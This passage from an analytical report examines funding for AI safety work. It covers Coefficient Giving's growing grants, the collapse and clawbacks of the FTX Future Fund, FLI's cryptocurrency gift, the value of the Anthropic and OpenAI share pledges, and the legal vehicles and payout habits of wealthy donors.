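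The next table shows its giving to AI work. The figures up to 2021 come from *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a database of events and grants in the field, and the 2023 figure comes from the funding overview. The rest come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | Technical safety |
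| 2016 | $6.6 million | Technical safety |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | Technical safety, including $30 million for OpenAI |
| 2021 | $81.7 million | Technical safety |
| 2023 | $46 million | AI safety grants in its public database |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |

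Fieldbuilding means training people and bringing them into the field. The jump between 2023 and 2024 is partly due to a change in what is counted. Published figures for this funder in 2024 are $28 million, $64 million and $168 million, because public databases omit some grants and each count defines AI safety differently. The last three rows are comparable with each other, and in them commitments grow about sixfold in two years.

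Early funding totals varied widely from year to year because a single large grant could make up much of a year's total. The most disputed grant is the $30 million given in March 2017 to OpenAI, then a non-profit research group and later one of the companies racing to build advanced AI. A reader replying to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from a Coefficient grantmaker, called the grant "fairly terrible" in hindsight. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which supplies policymakers with data on AI. Open Philanthropy also gave Redwood Research about $25 million between 2021 and 2023.

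Coefficient now makes much larger grants. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to this work, slightly more than in all of 2025. It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood is to receive more than $70 million over two years. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after Coefficient first spoke to him. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

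Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for the faster pace. Its leaders think AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and they want organisations to grow before new donors appear. An organisation needs time to hire and plan, so a dollar today helps it more than a dollar in two years. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its work.

Commitments are larger than grantees can spend in the same year. Coefficient has promised $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists a payment of $22.7 million in October 2026, almost exactly a third of that sum. If the billion dollars for 2026 includes other multi-year grants at their full value, much of it will pay for work in 2027 and 2028.

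Estimates of Coefficient's total giving differ. The Associated Press report on KSL put it at more than $8 billion since 2014, for all causes. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* implied about $4 billion. Coefficient expects to give $2 billion in 2026, which would explain only part of the gap, so the higher figure may include promises for later years. The growth in AI's share is clearer. AI safety made up about 12% of Open Philanthropy's giving from 2017 to around 2023, and AI commitments are about half of Coefficient's expected total for 2026.

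### What Coefficient says about its own dominance

By the Bulletin's figures, Coefficient supplied nearly three quarters of philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. In an October 2025 post, Coefficient acknowledged holding a "concentrated share" of this funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It said, for example, that it had been slow to see that better AI models made technical safety research more productive, and was still catching up. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund with several donors, was already paying for some of this research.

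Coefficient Giving cited other reasons for wanting more donors. Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient's staff consider excellent, such as grants to certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Policy groups also need funders who suit their politics or country. A European think tank, for example, has more influence if its money is recognisably European. Many grantees want less than half their income to come from any one source. For each $1 such a group raises from another donor, it can accept about $1 more from Good Ventures.

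Because of gaps like these, Coefficient estimated that it could usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Coefficient advises donors and wants more of them, and outsiders can't easily check its estimate. But other evidence also points to gaps. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* reports that by late 2024 Open Philanthropy was not funding, or not fully funding, many think tanks outside the United States and most agent foundations work, which studies idealised decision-makers mathematically. Open Philanthropy also could not give to political campaigns because it was a foundation.

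In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and reorganised its grants into 13 funds that outside donors can join. It wanted people to stop thinking of it as one family's giving arm. Transformer, which Coefficient funds, reported that Coefficient had raised more than $300 million from other donors over the previous few years, but that money was for global health and wellbeing. In AI safety, Good Ventures was still expected to supply about $1 billion in 2026. More donors through Coefficient would make the field less dependent on Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune, but the same staff would still decide which projects deserve money.

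### Smaller funders and governments

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Part-time advisers recommend the grants. In recent years SFF has made about 100 grants a year, totalling $30 million to $40 million annually. In its 2025 round, 86% of the $34 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Tallinn is more willing than most funders to support restrictions on AI, including off-switches and speed limits on development. He has also put money into Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses SFF's method of choosing grants and plans to run four rounds a year.

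Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, and much of the money it directs is theirs. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, supports academic research and made 27 AI safety grants in 2025. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, focuses on misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, but it is looking for new leaders and has slowed down.

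Some grantees have combined these sources. FAR.AI, a research organisation, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, with Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its main supporters, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But the Bulletin found that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders in 2026 had all been in the field for years. Rising public interest in AI had not yet attracted much money from new donors.

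Governments have become an important second source of funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists about $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute and related programmes, $74 million for a research programme at the British agency ARIA, $36.5 million for Canada's institute and $20 million from the US National Science Foundation, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. Smaller programmes in Australia, the United States and the European Union bring the total to about $340 million over several years.

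A claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is based on the same database. That claim is doubtful, because the database includes only $28 million from Open Philanthropy for 2024, a sixth of what Coefficient reports. By 2026 philanthropy was clearly ahead. Government money also pays for different work. Much of it goes to official institutes and their research programmes, and it is unlikely to support groups that campaign against government policy.

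AI companies also spend money on safety. The funding overview estimated the cost of the safety teams at four companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, by multiplying the teams' likely size by the average salary and doubling the result to cover other expenses. This gave about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Anthropic then had fewer than 200 employees, so the estimate is far too low for 2026.

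### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field seemed to have a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported effective altruism. In late February his foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. *Announcing the Future Fund* named Nick Beckstead as chief executive and Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan as the other three team members.

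By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them and $20 million. The rest went to causes such as preventing pandemics and building up effective altruism. FTX Future Fund (2022) described the year as a test of new ways to give money away, and it used three channels:

| Channel | Grants and investments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors and grant recommenders | 168 | $31 million |
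| Open call for applications | 69 | $27 million |
| Chosen by the fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million |

The most unusual part of the FTX Future Fund was its network of regrantors. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) explained that large funders often do not know about the best opportunities, so the fund would give budgets to people who might. The program began with about 20 regrantors and had more than 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. About 60 other people could recommend grants but had no budget. Staff checked each proposal for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on how much they gave and how well they chose.

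The open call gave applicants three weeks and drew more than 1,700 proposals, of which the fund accepted about 4%. Staff thought it went somewhat worse than expected and that their time was more than twice as valuable on other work. The fund was set up to test new methods, but more than half of the money went through 25 grants that staff found themselves. Regranting produced many small grants quickly, but it did not replace a small team making large ones. The fund planned to review the regranting programme in the autumn, but FTX collapsed in November, too early to judge whether most of the grants had worked.

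Speed and personal networks also led the fund to make grants to organizations with ties to its own team. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund gave $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, which listed Beckstead and MacAskill as advisers.

#### Unpaid grants and clawbacks

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned the same day and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, according to American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. An unnamed source in Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* said about $90 million of promised grants would never be paid. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records about $160 million in promised grants across all causes. If both figures are right, more than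 half the money never arrived. The database also lists $18.7 million paid out, but that covers only named AI safety grants, so it can't be compared directly with the $160 million.

Grantees that had already been paid risked having to return the money. The managers of a bankrupt company can demand back money it gave away shortly before it failed, so that they can repay its creditors. This is called a clawback. FTX's new managers listed more than 1,200 donations and pursued the largest first. By the time a court-appointed examiner reported in 2024, they had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court, according to Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*, which relayed the finding to affected charities. Nover's *Hard Numbers* reports that they also considered reclaiming $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

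Clawbacks were hardest on groups that had already spent the money. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs an online forum for AI safety research, had received about $4 million and spent nearly all of it before FTX's bankruptcy. Lightcone says that FTX's managers rejected its offer of a partial repayment and that it ran out of money in early 2023.

At least two organisations, the research organisation MITRE and the statistics website Our World in Data, noticed warning signs and did not go ahead with Future Fund grants. Neither would say what the signs were, but their decisions show that some prospective recipients could spot trouble without knowing about the fraud.

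#### What changed afterwards

Open Philanthropy limited the damage from FTX's collapse. It temporarily paused most of its longtermist funding, meaning grants for work on humanity's long-term future, but kept its existing promises and still considered urgent requests, according to its statement *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. It also invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had lost money, and it granted a total of $753,162 to help people whose career plans the collapse had interrupted.

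Effective Ventures, the parent body of several effective altruism charities, returned all of the $26.8 million it had received in 2022 from FTX and its foundation. In *EV updates*, it announced stricter checks on donors, larger legal teams and a plan to turn its projects into independent organisations. A law firm it had hired found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud at FTX.

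The head of Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research on animal welfare, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But finding other funders proved difficult, and losing one large donor mainly led to greater reliance on the other. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, four small new funders planned to give a total of $8.5 million to $9.7 million in 2023, and some of that may not have been new money.

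FTX's collapse is weak evidence against fast grantmaking, because the fraud would have ruined a slower fund too. It is much stronger evidence against planning around money a donor has promised but not yet paid. The donor's wealth, the fund's income and the legal safety of past grants all depended on FTX, so all three disappeared at once.

Donors with AI shares pose a somewhat different danger. The biosecurity researcher Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that charities would not have to return gifts of honestly earned Anthropic stock even if the industry collapsed. Future grants would still shrink. Having ten donors protects a charity if one of them changes his mind, but not if all ten hold Anthropic shares and the price falls by 80%.

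### The Future of Life Institute's cryptocurrency

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI tokens worth about $665 million in 2021, a year before the Future Fund opened. They were mostly Shiba Inu, a currency that began as a joke. Its creators had sent Buterin a large part of the supply without being asked. His gift to FLI was worth about six times the total AI safety grants that the funding overview counted for 2024.

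A charity may not be able to spend the full valuation of a large holding of a thinly traded token, because selling the holding pushes down the token's price. One reader of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* assumed that FLI could turn a gift valued at $600 million into about $300 million in cash and might then grant $30 million a year for ten years.

FLI's visible grants have been much smaller. The overview put them at roughly $5 million in 2024, less than 1% of the gift's original value. The 5% rate that private foundations must meet would have come to $33 million. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists $39 million of FLI grants up to mid-2026, about 6% of the gift even if it funded all of them. Some of the money paid for fellowships in Buterin's name for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who study existential risks from AI. FLI has also contributed to SFF's grant rounds.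 Its total spending was higher, because grant lists leave out its own staff and campaigns, including its March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

A slow start had advantages. FLI could build its own programmes without promising grantees money it might not have, and it still existed after FTX failed. But the delay was harmful if early research and training matter as much as Coefficient now believes. An extra $30 million would have equalled about 18% of Coefficient's commitments to AI work in 2024, but equals less than 3% in 2026. A donor with a volatile asset can avoid part of this trade-off by selling early and granting the proceeds over several years, because the donor can sell before anyone has found enough good projects.

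## How much AI wealth is promised to philanthropy

Anthropic, its founders and its employees have promised shares to public purposes that are worth about $248 billion at the company's IPO price. The OpenAI Foundation's stake adds about $222 billion, for a total of $470 billion. Ransohoff's estimate in May was $370 billion. Most of the increase comes from a fund that Anthropic had not announced then.

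### Ransohoff's calculation in May

The estimate had three parts.

| Source | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | about $220 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | $900 billion × 13% × 80% | about $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | – | about $60 billion |
| Total | | about $370 billion |

Ransohoff then assumed that donors would give away 10% of the total each year, or $37 billion. For her higher estimate, she doubled the valuations and raised the rate to 15%, which gives $111 billion, or about $100 billion. Americans gave $592.5 billion to charity in 2024, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review, so $37 billion and $100 billion equal roughly 6% and 17% of that total.

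The OpenAI figure had the best support. OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion after a funding round in March (Ruwitch, 2026), and the size of the foundation's stake was public. The main weakness is that the valuation reflects what a few investors paid for a small part of the company, and the foundation might not be able to sell a quarter of OpenAI at that price.

For the founders, the $900 billion valuation was slightly low. Nine days after the essay appeared, Anthropic announced a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. But the 13% was probably too high, because a company's shares can be counted in two ways. Bercea, in *Anthropic IPO*, takes both counts from the final prospectus:

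- Anthropic has 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the listing, worth $1.10 trillion at $83 each.
- The fully diluted count is about 18.14 billion shares, worth $1.5 trillion. It adds stock options, restricted stock and other shares that the company has committed to issue.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the seven founders as holding between 241 million and 245 million shares each at the end of September, for a total of 1.70 billion. That is 12.9% of the outstanding shares but only 9.4% of the fully diluted count, which most reported valuations use, including the $1.5 trillion. Multiplying $1.5 trillion by 13% and then by 80% therefore gives $156 billion for the founders' pledges, which is about $45 billion too much. Ransohoff seems to have made the same mistake on a smaller scale. With the lower percentage, her $90 billion would have been roughly $70 billion.

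Ransohoff's $60 billion employee figure was the weakest. The number of shares Anthropic had set aside to match employees' pledges became public only on 26 October, in the company's registration statement. At a $900 billion valuation, the pledges and match now known would have been worth about $40 billion, a third less than Ransohoff's figure.

### The founders' pledges

After selling some of their shares in the IPO, the founders hold about 1.68 billion. Eighty per cent of that is 1.34 billion shares, worth $111 billion at $83 each, which is close to the $112 billion in an Associated Press story carried by KSL.

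KSL describes the promise as 80% of the founders' equity, while Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes it as 80% of their wealth. The difference is probably small for now, because most of the founders' wealth is likely Anthropic stock. It could matter later if they sell shares and invest the money elsewhere.

### The employee match

Anthropic adds three shares for each share that a longer-serving employee pledges to charity, and one for each share that a newer employee pledges, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch. Employees choose the causes. With the match, a longer-serving employee who pledges 1,000 shares directs 4,000 shares to charity, worth $332,000 at the IPO price. A newer employee who pledges the same number directs 2,000 shares,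 worth $166,000.

The company pays its part in Class N shares, which carry no votes but have the same claim on Anthropic's profits as ordinary shares. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, employees also receive special Class E votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge.

Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. At $83 each, those shares are worth about $46 billion. How many shares employees themselves have pledged is less certain, but the reserve gives a rough range. They would have pledged about 183 million shares, worth $15 billion, if every pledge earned the higher match rate, and 550 million, worth $46 billion, if every pledge earned the lower one.

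TechCrunch estimated the employees' own pledges at $23 billion when the share price was about $95. That implies about 240 million shares, worth $20 billion at the IPO price, and an average match of about 2.3 shares for each share pledged. If *x* is the fraction of pledged shares that are matched at the higher rate, then 3*x* + (1 − *x*) = 2.3, so *x* is about 0.65.

Roughly two thirds of the pledged shares would then come from longer-serving employees. They are probably a minority of the staff, since the company grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. Much of the employee money may therefore depend on what a few hundred early employees decide.

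Pledges made after September would add to these amounts. The company probably adds its shares only when an employee actually gives. If so, a broken pledge would reduce the amounts by the company's shares as well as the employee's.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, eight days before it published its registration statement. The fund's 5% stake in the company is nearly 850 million shares, worth about $71 billion at the IPO price. Anthropic described the fund as having "a structure that increases the stake as the company grows".

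#### Legal form and control

The fund will be an Anthropic-owned company rather than a non-profit, which gives it more freedom in how it spends, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic mette il 5% delle azioni in un Public Benefit Fund*.

Anthropic has not said who will choose the recipients. As the fund's sole owner, the company will have the final say unless it adopts rules that limit its power. Because the fund will hold Class N shares, its holdings will not give anyone extra votes at Anthropic.

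The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that already owns its OpenAI shares, whereas the fund's shares will belong to a subsidiary of the company that issued them, and the public will benefit only when the fund spends money or gives shares away. A cautious estimate could leave the fund out, which would reduce the total to about $400 billion. That is only 8% more than Ransohoff's figure, although Anthropic's valuation had risen by two thirds from the $900 billion she used. Her percentages for the founders and employees were too high, and correcting them offsets most of the increase in the share price.

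#### The rule for adding shares

The fund may receive another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises 50% from a set baseline. Anthropic compared this with pay packages that give technology executives more stock as their companies grow, except that the extra shares would go to the public benefit. But the board can decide not to add the shares, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

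UA.News puts the first threshold at about $124.50 a share, 50% above the IPO price. At that price, the fund's original shares would be worth $106 billion, and the additional 2% of the company, about 340 million shares, would bring the fund to $148 billion. A 50% rise in the share price could more than double the fund's value.

The next threshold is less clear. It would be $166 if each step is 50% of the IPO price, or about $187 if each step is 50% above the previous threshold.

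#### What the fund can pay for

The fund's shares cannot be used for lobbying or political giving, but Anthropic can still spend other money on politics, as it did when it donated to Public First Action.

Anthropic promised $200 million for studying AI's effects on workers before the fund existed, though UA.News, following TechCrunch, calls it the fund's first commitment. TechDefused's *Anthropic pledges $200 million to study AI’s job and economic impact* had reported the promise by June, and Business Standard quotes Anthropic's October announcement as describing the money as already committed. The money was to start an Economic Futures Research Fund, which would pay for research trials and evaluations of programmes. Anthropic announced a $150 million national fellowship for people early in their careers at the same time.

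If the Public Benefit Fund does pay the $200 million, that would be less than 0.3% of the fund's value at the IPO price and would give little indication of how the rest will be spent. The fund did not pay for Anthropic's $50 million donation to the city of San Francisco in late 2026, according to a company representative.

### Checking the parts against Anthropic's 20%

Anthropic said in October that roughly 20% of its shares would serve the public good. The founders' pledges, the fund, the employees' pledges and the match total about 2.98 billion shares, which is 16.5% of the fully diluted count and 22.6% of the shares outstanding.

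Part of the difference is due to timing. Anthropic made the statement in October, and in November it issued about 1.27 billion new shares in the IPO and a private sale to other companies. Without those shares, the fully diluted count is about 16.9 billion. The fund's 850 million shares are 5% of that, which suggests that Anthropic used a similar count in October. On that count, the four parts make up 17.7% of the company.

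The remaining gap is about 390 million shares, worth $32 billion at the IPO price. Anthropic may have rounded up or included shares that employees had already given away. It has published no breakdown that would show which, so the $470 billion total excludes these shares.

Some shares could also be counted twice. TechCrunch's total of about $156 billion covers the fund, the employees' pledges and the match at $95 a share, but not the founders' pledges. Adding the fund again would overstate the total by about $80 billion. A smaller overlap is possible if any founders have pledged shares through the employee programme.

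### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

OpenAI has not listed its shares, so the foundation's 26% stake has no market price. At the March valuation of $852 billion, the stake is worth about $222 billion, nearly half of the combined total.

That valuation is now nine months old. Anthropic's valuation rose by about 55% between its May funding round and its IPO. If OpenAI's had risen as much since March, the foundation's stake would be worth about $345 billion. Each $100 billion change in OpenAI's value changes the value of the stake by $26 billion. New funding rounds could also reduce the foundation's percentage, since the company usually issues new shares to investors.

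### What happens if share prices halve or double

The next table shows what the promises would be worth at half the IPO price, at the IPO price and at twice that price, assuming OpenAI's value moves in the same proportion. The last column includes one 2% addition to the Public Benefit Fund.

| Source | Holding | At $41.50 | At $83 | At $166 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1.34 billion shares | $56 billion | $111 billion | $223 billion |
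| Public Benefit Fund | 850 million shares | $35 billion | $71 billion | $198 billion |
| Employees' pledges | about 240 million shares | $10 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| Company match | 550 million shares | $23 billion | $46 billion | $91 billion |
| Anthropic total | 2.98 billion shares | $124 billion | $248 billion | $552 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $111 billion | $222 billion | $443 billion |
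| Combined total | | $235 billion | $470 billion | $995 billion |

At the 10% annual payout rate Ransohoff uses, these totals would support giving of about $24 billion, $47 billion and $100 billion a year. The highest matches her upper figure without raising the payout rate to 15%.

Price changes on this scale are quite possible. The rise in Anthropic's shares between 25 and 30 November added roughly $97 billion to the value of the promises. The two companies also compete in the same industry and share many investors and suppliers, so if one fell in value, the other probably would too. The Associated Press, in the KSL report, listed high borrowing costs and recent trouble at the chipmaker Nvidia among the reasons for doubt about how much money will be available.

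Even an accurate share price may overstate what the donors could raise. They have promised about three times as many Anthropic shares as the 980 million sold in the IPO, which was the largest in Wall Street's history. Selling them all within a few months would probably push the price down. Selling over several years would reduce this problem but leave the unsold shares exposed to market changes for longer.

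Berger's warning about the wide range of possible outcomes still applies to these figures. In the discussion that KSL quotes, he also said that his own organisation, Coefficient Giving, "might grow a lot", but he did not expect it to dominate and saw plenty of room for other funders.

### Money outside the total

Both estimates leave out some charitable AI wealth. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and a spokesperson told The New York Times that he and Tuna moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. The spokesperson did not name the non-profit. The total also leaves out anything that OpenAI's employees or the owners of other AI companies may give.

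None of the $470 billion is reserved for AI risk. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of the employee money would go to AI safety research and groups associated with effective altruism. The founders may have broader interests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says at least one of them plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children. If a tenth of the money went to AI risk, Ransohoff's 10% payout rate would now provide about $4.7 billion a year, compared with $3.7 billion based on her own total.

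## How much of the promised money becomes grants

The $470 billion in promised and donated AI shares could plausibly provide about $5 billion a year for work on AI risk, but the figure could be under $1 billion or over $40 billion. It depends on share prices, how many donors keep their promises, how fast the funds holding the money pay it out, and how much goes to other causes. The speed of payout is the hardest to predict because the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund account for more than 60% of the total, and no law currently requires either to spend a minimum amount each year.

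### Legal vehicles and their rules

The vehicle a donor chooses affects how long the money can wait and whether it can pay for political work.

| Vehicle | Tax deduction for the donor | Minimum payout | Lobbying | Election campaigns | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | About 5% of assets a year | Almost none | No | Assets and every grant |
| Public charity | Yes | None | Limited | No | Accounts, but not donors' names |
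| Donor-advised fund | Yes | None | Almost none | No | The sponsor's grants, but not which account paid |
| Philanthropic LLC | Only when it gives to a charity | None | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| 501(c)(4) group | No | None | Unlimited | Yes, but not as its main activity | Accounts, but not donors' names |

A public charity either gets support from many donors or does a particular job, such as running a hospital or university. A philanthropic LLC (limited liability company) is an ordinary company that a donor uses for giving. A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that promotes "social welfare" and can campaign for new laws.

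#### The 1969 law

The strict rules for private foundations date from the Tax Reform Act of 1969. Wright Patman, a Texas congressman who spent much of the 1960s investigating foundations, argued that rich families used them to avoid tax while keeping control of their companies. In 1965 the Treasury reported that some donors did business with their own foundations, and that some foundations held shares that paid almost no dividends, so charities waited years for any benefit. The Ford Foundation then angered many politicians by paying for voter registration in Cleveland before the city elected its first Black mayor in 1967, and by giving grants to eight of Robert Kennedy's aides after his assassination in 1968.

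Congress banned most dealings between a foundation and its donors, and taxed any money a foundation spent on lobbying or campaigning. It also set a minimum payout, at first about 6% of assets or the foundation's whole income, whichever was higher. Since 1981 the minimum has been 5% of assets. Nick Allardice, who runs GiveDirectly, and David Goldberg, who founded the charity Founders Pledge, write in the Fortune commentary *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (2026) that Congress set the minimum to stop charitable vehicles from becoming permanent tax shelters.

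The act also generally bars a foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The foundation usually has five years to sell any excess it receives as a gift. Congress wanted to end arrangements like the Ford family's, in which the foundation held most of the shares while the family kept voting control.

This limit probably won't affect the Anthropic founders, who each own less than 2% of the company's shares, but it could affect the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of OpenAI. In the Asterisk discussion, Berger said the foundation is technically still a public charity, but he expects it to become a private foundation eventually. It might then have to sell part of its stake, and it would have to pay out about $11 billion a year at OpenAI's March valuation. The foundation has promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, which is less than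 0.5% of its stake's value.

#### What the rules mean for AI work

The ban on lobbying stops a private foundation from paying for a campaign to pass a particular AI bill, but the foundation can still fund non-partisan research on the bill. It can also give general support to a public charity that does some lobbying. Larger public charities can choose a rule that lets them spend up to $1 million a year on lobbying.

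Some AI safety researchers work alone, and a DAF can't make grants to individuals. An Anthropic employee who wants to support one of these researchers from a DAF has to go through a charity.

LLCs avoid nearly all of these restrictions. *How America's Most Generous Philanthropists Are Giving Big* (Sakaue, Lewis-LaMonica and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 40% of the 25 most generous American donors had one, and that nearly all of these LLCs were less than ten years old. One of those donors, the former energy trader John Arnold, turned his foundation into an LLC so that the same staff could research a policy and argue for it.

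Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund will also be an LLC, and the company has not announced a timetable for spending the money, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. Anthropic plans to issue a public-benefit report, according to The Straits Times. Outsiders will depend largely on that report, since an LLC doesn't have to publish its grants.

Large donors often use several vehicles at once. When Sakaue and colleagues wrote, Moskovitz and Tuna were using a private foundation (Good Ventures), a public charity, an LLC, a 501(c)(4) group and at least one donor-advised fund. This let them invest in a plant-based meat company and support housing advocacy, as well as make ordinary grants.

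### Public First Action and political money

Some AI money pays for political work outside charity. Anthropic, for example, gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns for AI safeguards and works with both Republicans and Democrats (Anthropic, 2026). The company wants governments to have the power to check developers' safety claims and, eventually, to block models that could cause a catastrophe.

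The law allows a 501(c)(4) group to spend some of its money on elections. Anthropic restricted both gifts to public education and policy work, and prohibited using them to influence the election of any candidate. This restriction may have little effect, because a group that receives $40 million for policy work can spend more of its other income on elections.

The $40 million equals about 2% of what philanthropic funders expect to spend on AI risk in 2026. It came from the company, not from shares promised to charity, so the estimate at the end of this section leaves it out. Founders and employees can also make political gifts from the shares they keep. Total spending on AI governance could therefore be well above the charitable figure.

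### What Giving Pledge signers have given

The Giving Pledge is the best available evidence on whether very rich people keep voluntary promises to give. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched it in 2010. Signers promise at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death, and the organisers don't check what anyone gives.

*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) uses public announcements and press reports to estimate what share of their wealth living signers have given away. It divides the amount each signer has given by that amount plus the signer's current wealth. Laura and John Arnold, for example, had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so their share was 4.76 / (4.76 + 2.93), or 62%.

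In 2010, 57 American individuals, couples and families became the first to sign the Giving Pledge. Of the signers still living, only the Arnolds had given away more than half their wealth. Thirty-two of the 57 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 166% after inflation.

The record of signers who have died is better, but still poor. Of the 22 Americans in this group, eight had given away at least half of their wealth and 13 had given less, although some estates were not yet settled. These counts omit one person, possibly Chuck Feeney, a founder of Duty Free Shoppers, who gave away his entire $8 billion fortune while he was alive. If so, nine of the 22 kept the pledge.

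The method produces low percentages for donors whose remaining wealth grows quickly. Suppose a woman with $2 billion gives away half, and the remaining $1 billion grows to $4 billion. Her result would be 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, although she gave away half of what she had. Signers who are still alive can also keep the pledge through their wills.

In another way the method is generous, because it counts money as given once it reaches the donor's own foundation. About 80% of the $206 billion that the 2010 signers had given went to private foundations. But the 44 foundations that belonged to living signers had a median payout rate of 9.2% in 2023, nearly twice the legal minimum. The longer delay came before the money reached the foundations, while it was still private wealth. Collins and colleagues want Congress to tighten the rules on foundations and DAFs, but this finding suggests that tighter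 payout rules would not address this larger problem.

### Why rich donors give slowly

Reich estimates that wealthy people give away 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year. Sakaue and colleagues at Bridgespan, a non-profit that advises donors and charities, reached a similar estimate: American families with more than $500 million gave away 1.2% to 1.3% of their assets in 2023. Shares in large American companies had returned an average of more than 9% a year over the previous two decades. A fortune that grows by 9% a year doubles in about nine years even if its owner gives away 1.2% of it annually.

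In *Slow Philanthropy*, Bridgespan co-founder Bradach offers several explanations for slow giving. Donors who accept failed investments as a normal part of business are much more afraid of failed grants. Many also insist on approving every grant, or any spending above $10,000, although they rarely work on their giving for more than a day a week. Their wealth managers usually earn more when clients keep their money invested. Donors also face no penalty for waiting. Bradach has met people over 75 who intend to give away most of their fortune but have no plan for doing it.

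Much of this evidence comes from conversations with clients, who may prefer explanations that flatter them. Bradach quotes an observer of the field who offers a simpler explanation, that most billionaires would rather stay billionaires. Bradach thinks this is true of some donors but that it doesn't explain the many who seem sincere.

Bradach found that donors act more readily when they can commit the money first and choose the recipients later. Founders Pledge works this way, asking founders to promise part of their shares to charity while their companies are young. Since 2015 more than 2,300 founders have pledged shares now worth over $13.6 billion, and about $1.9 billion, or 14%, has reached the non-profit sector. This is a close precedent for Anthropic's employee pledges. Many of the founders' companies have probably not yet been sold or listed, so the 14% doesn't mean that the other founders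 broke their promises.

### The dispute over donor-advised funds

DAFs also let donors commit money before choosing who receives it, and Anthropic's employees are likely to use them. The company works with DAF providers such as Daffy, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

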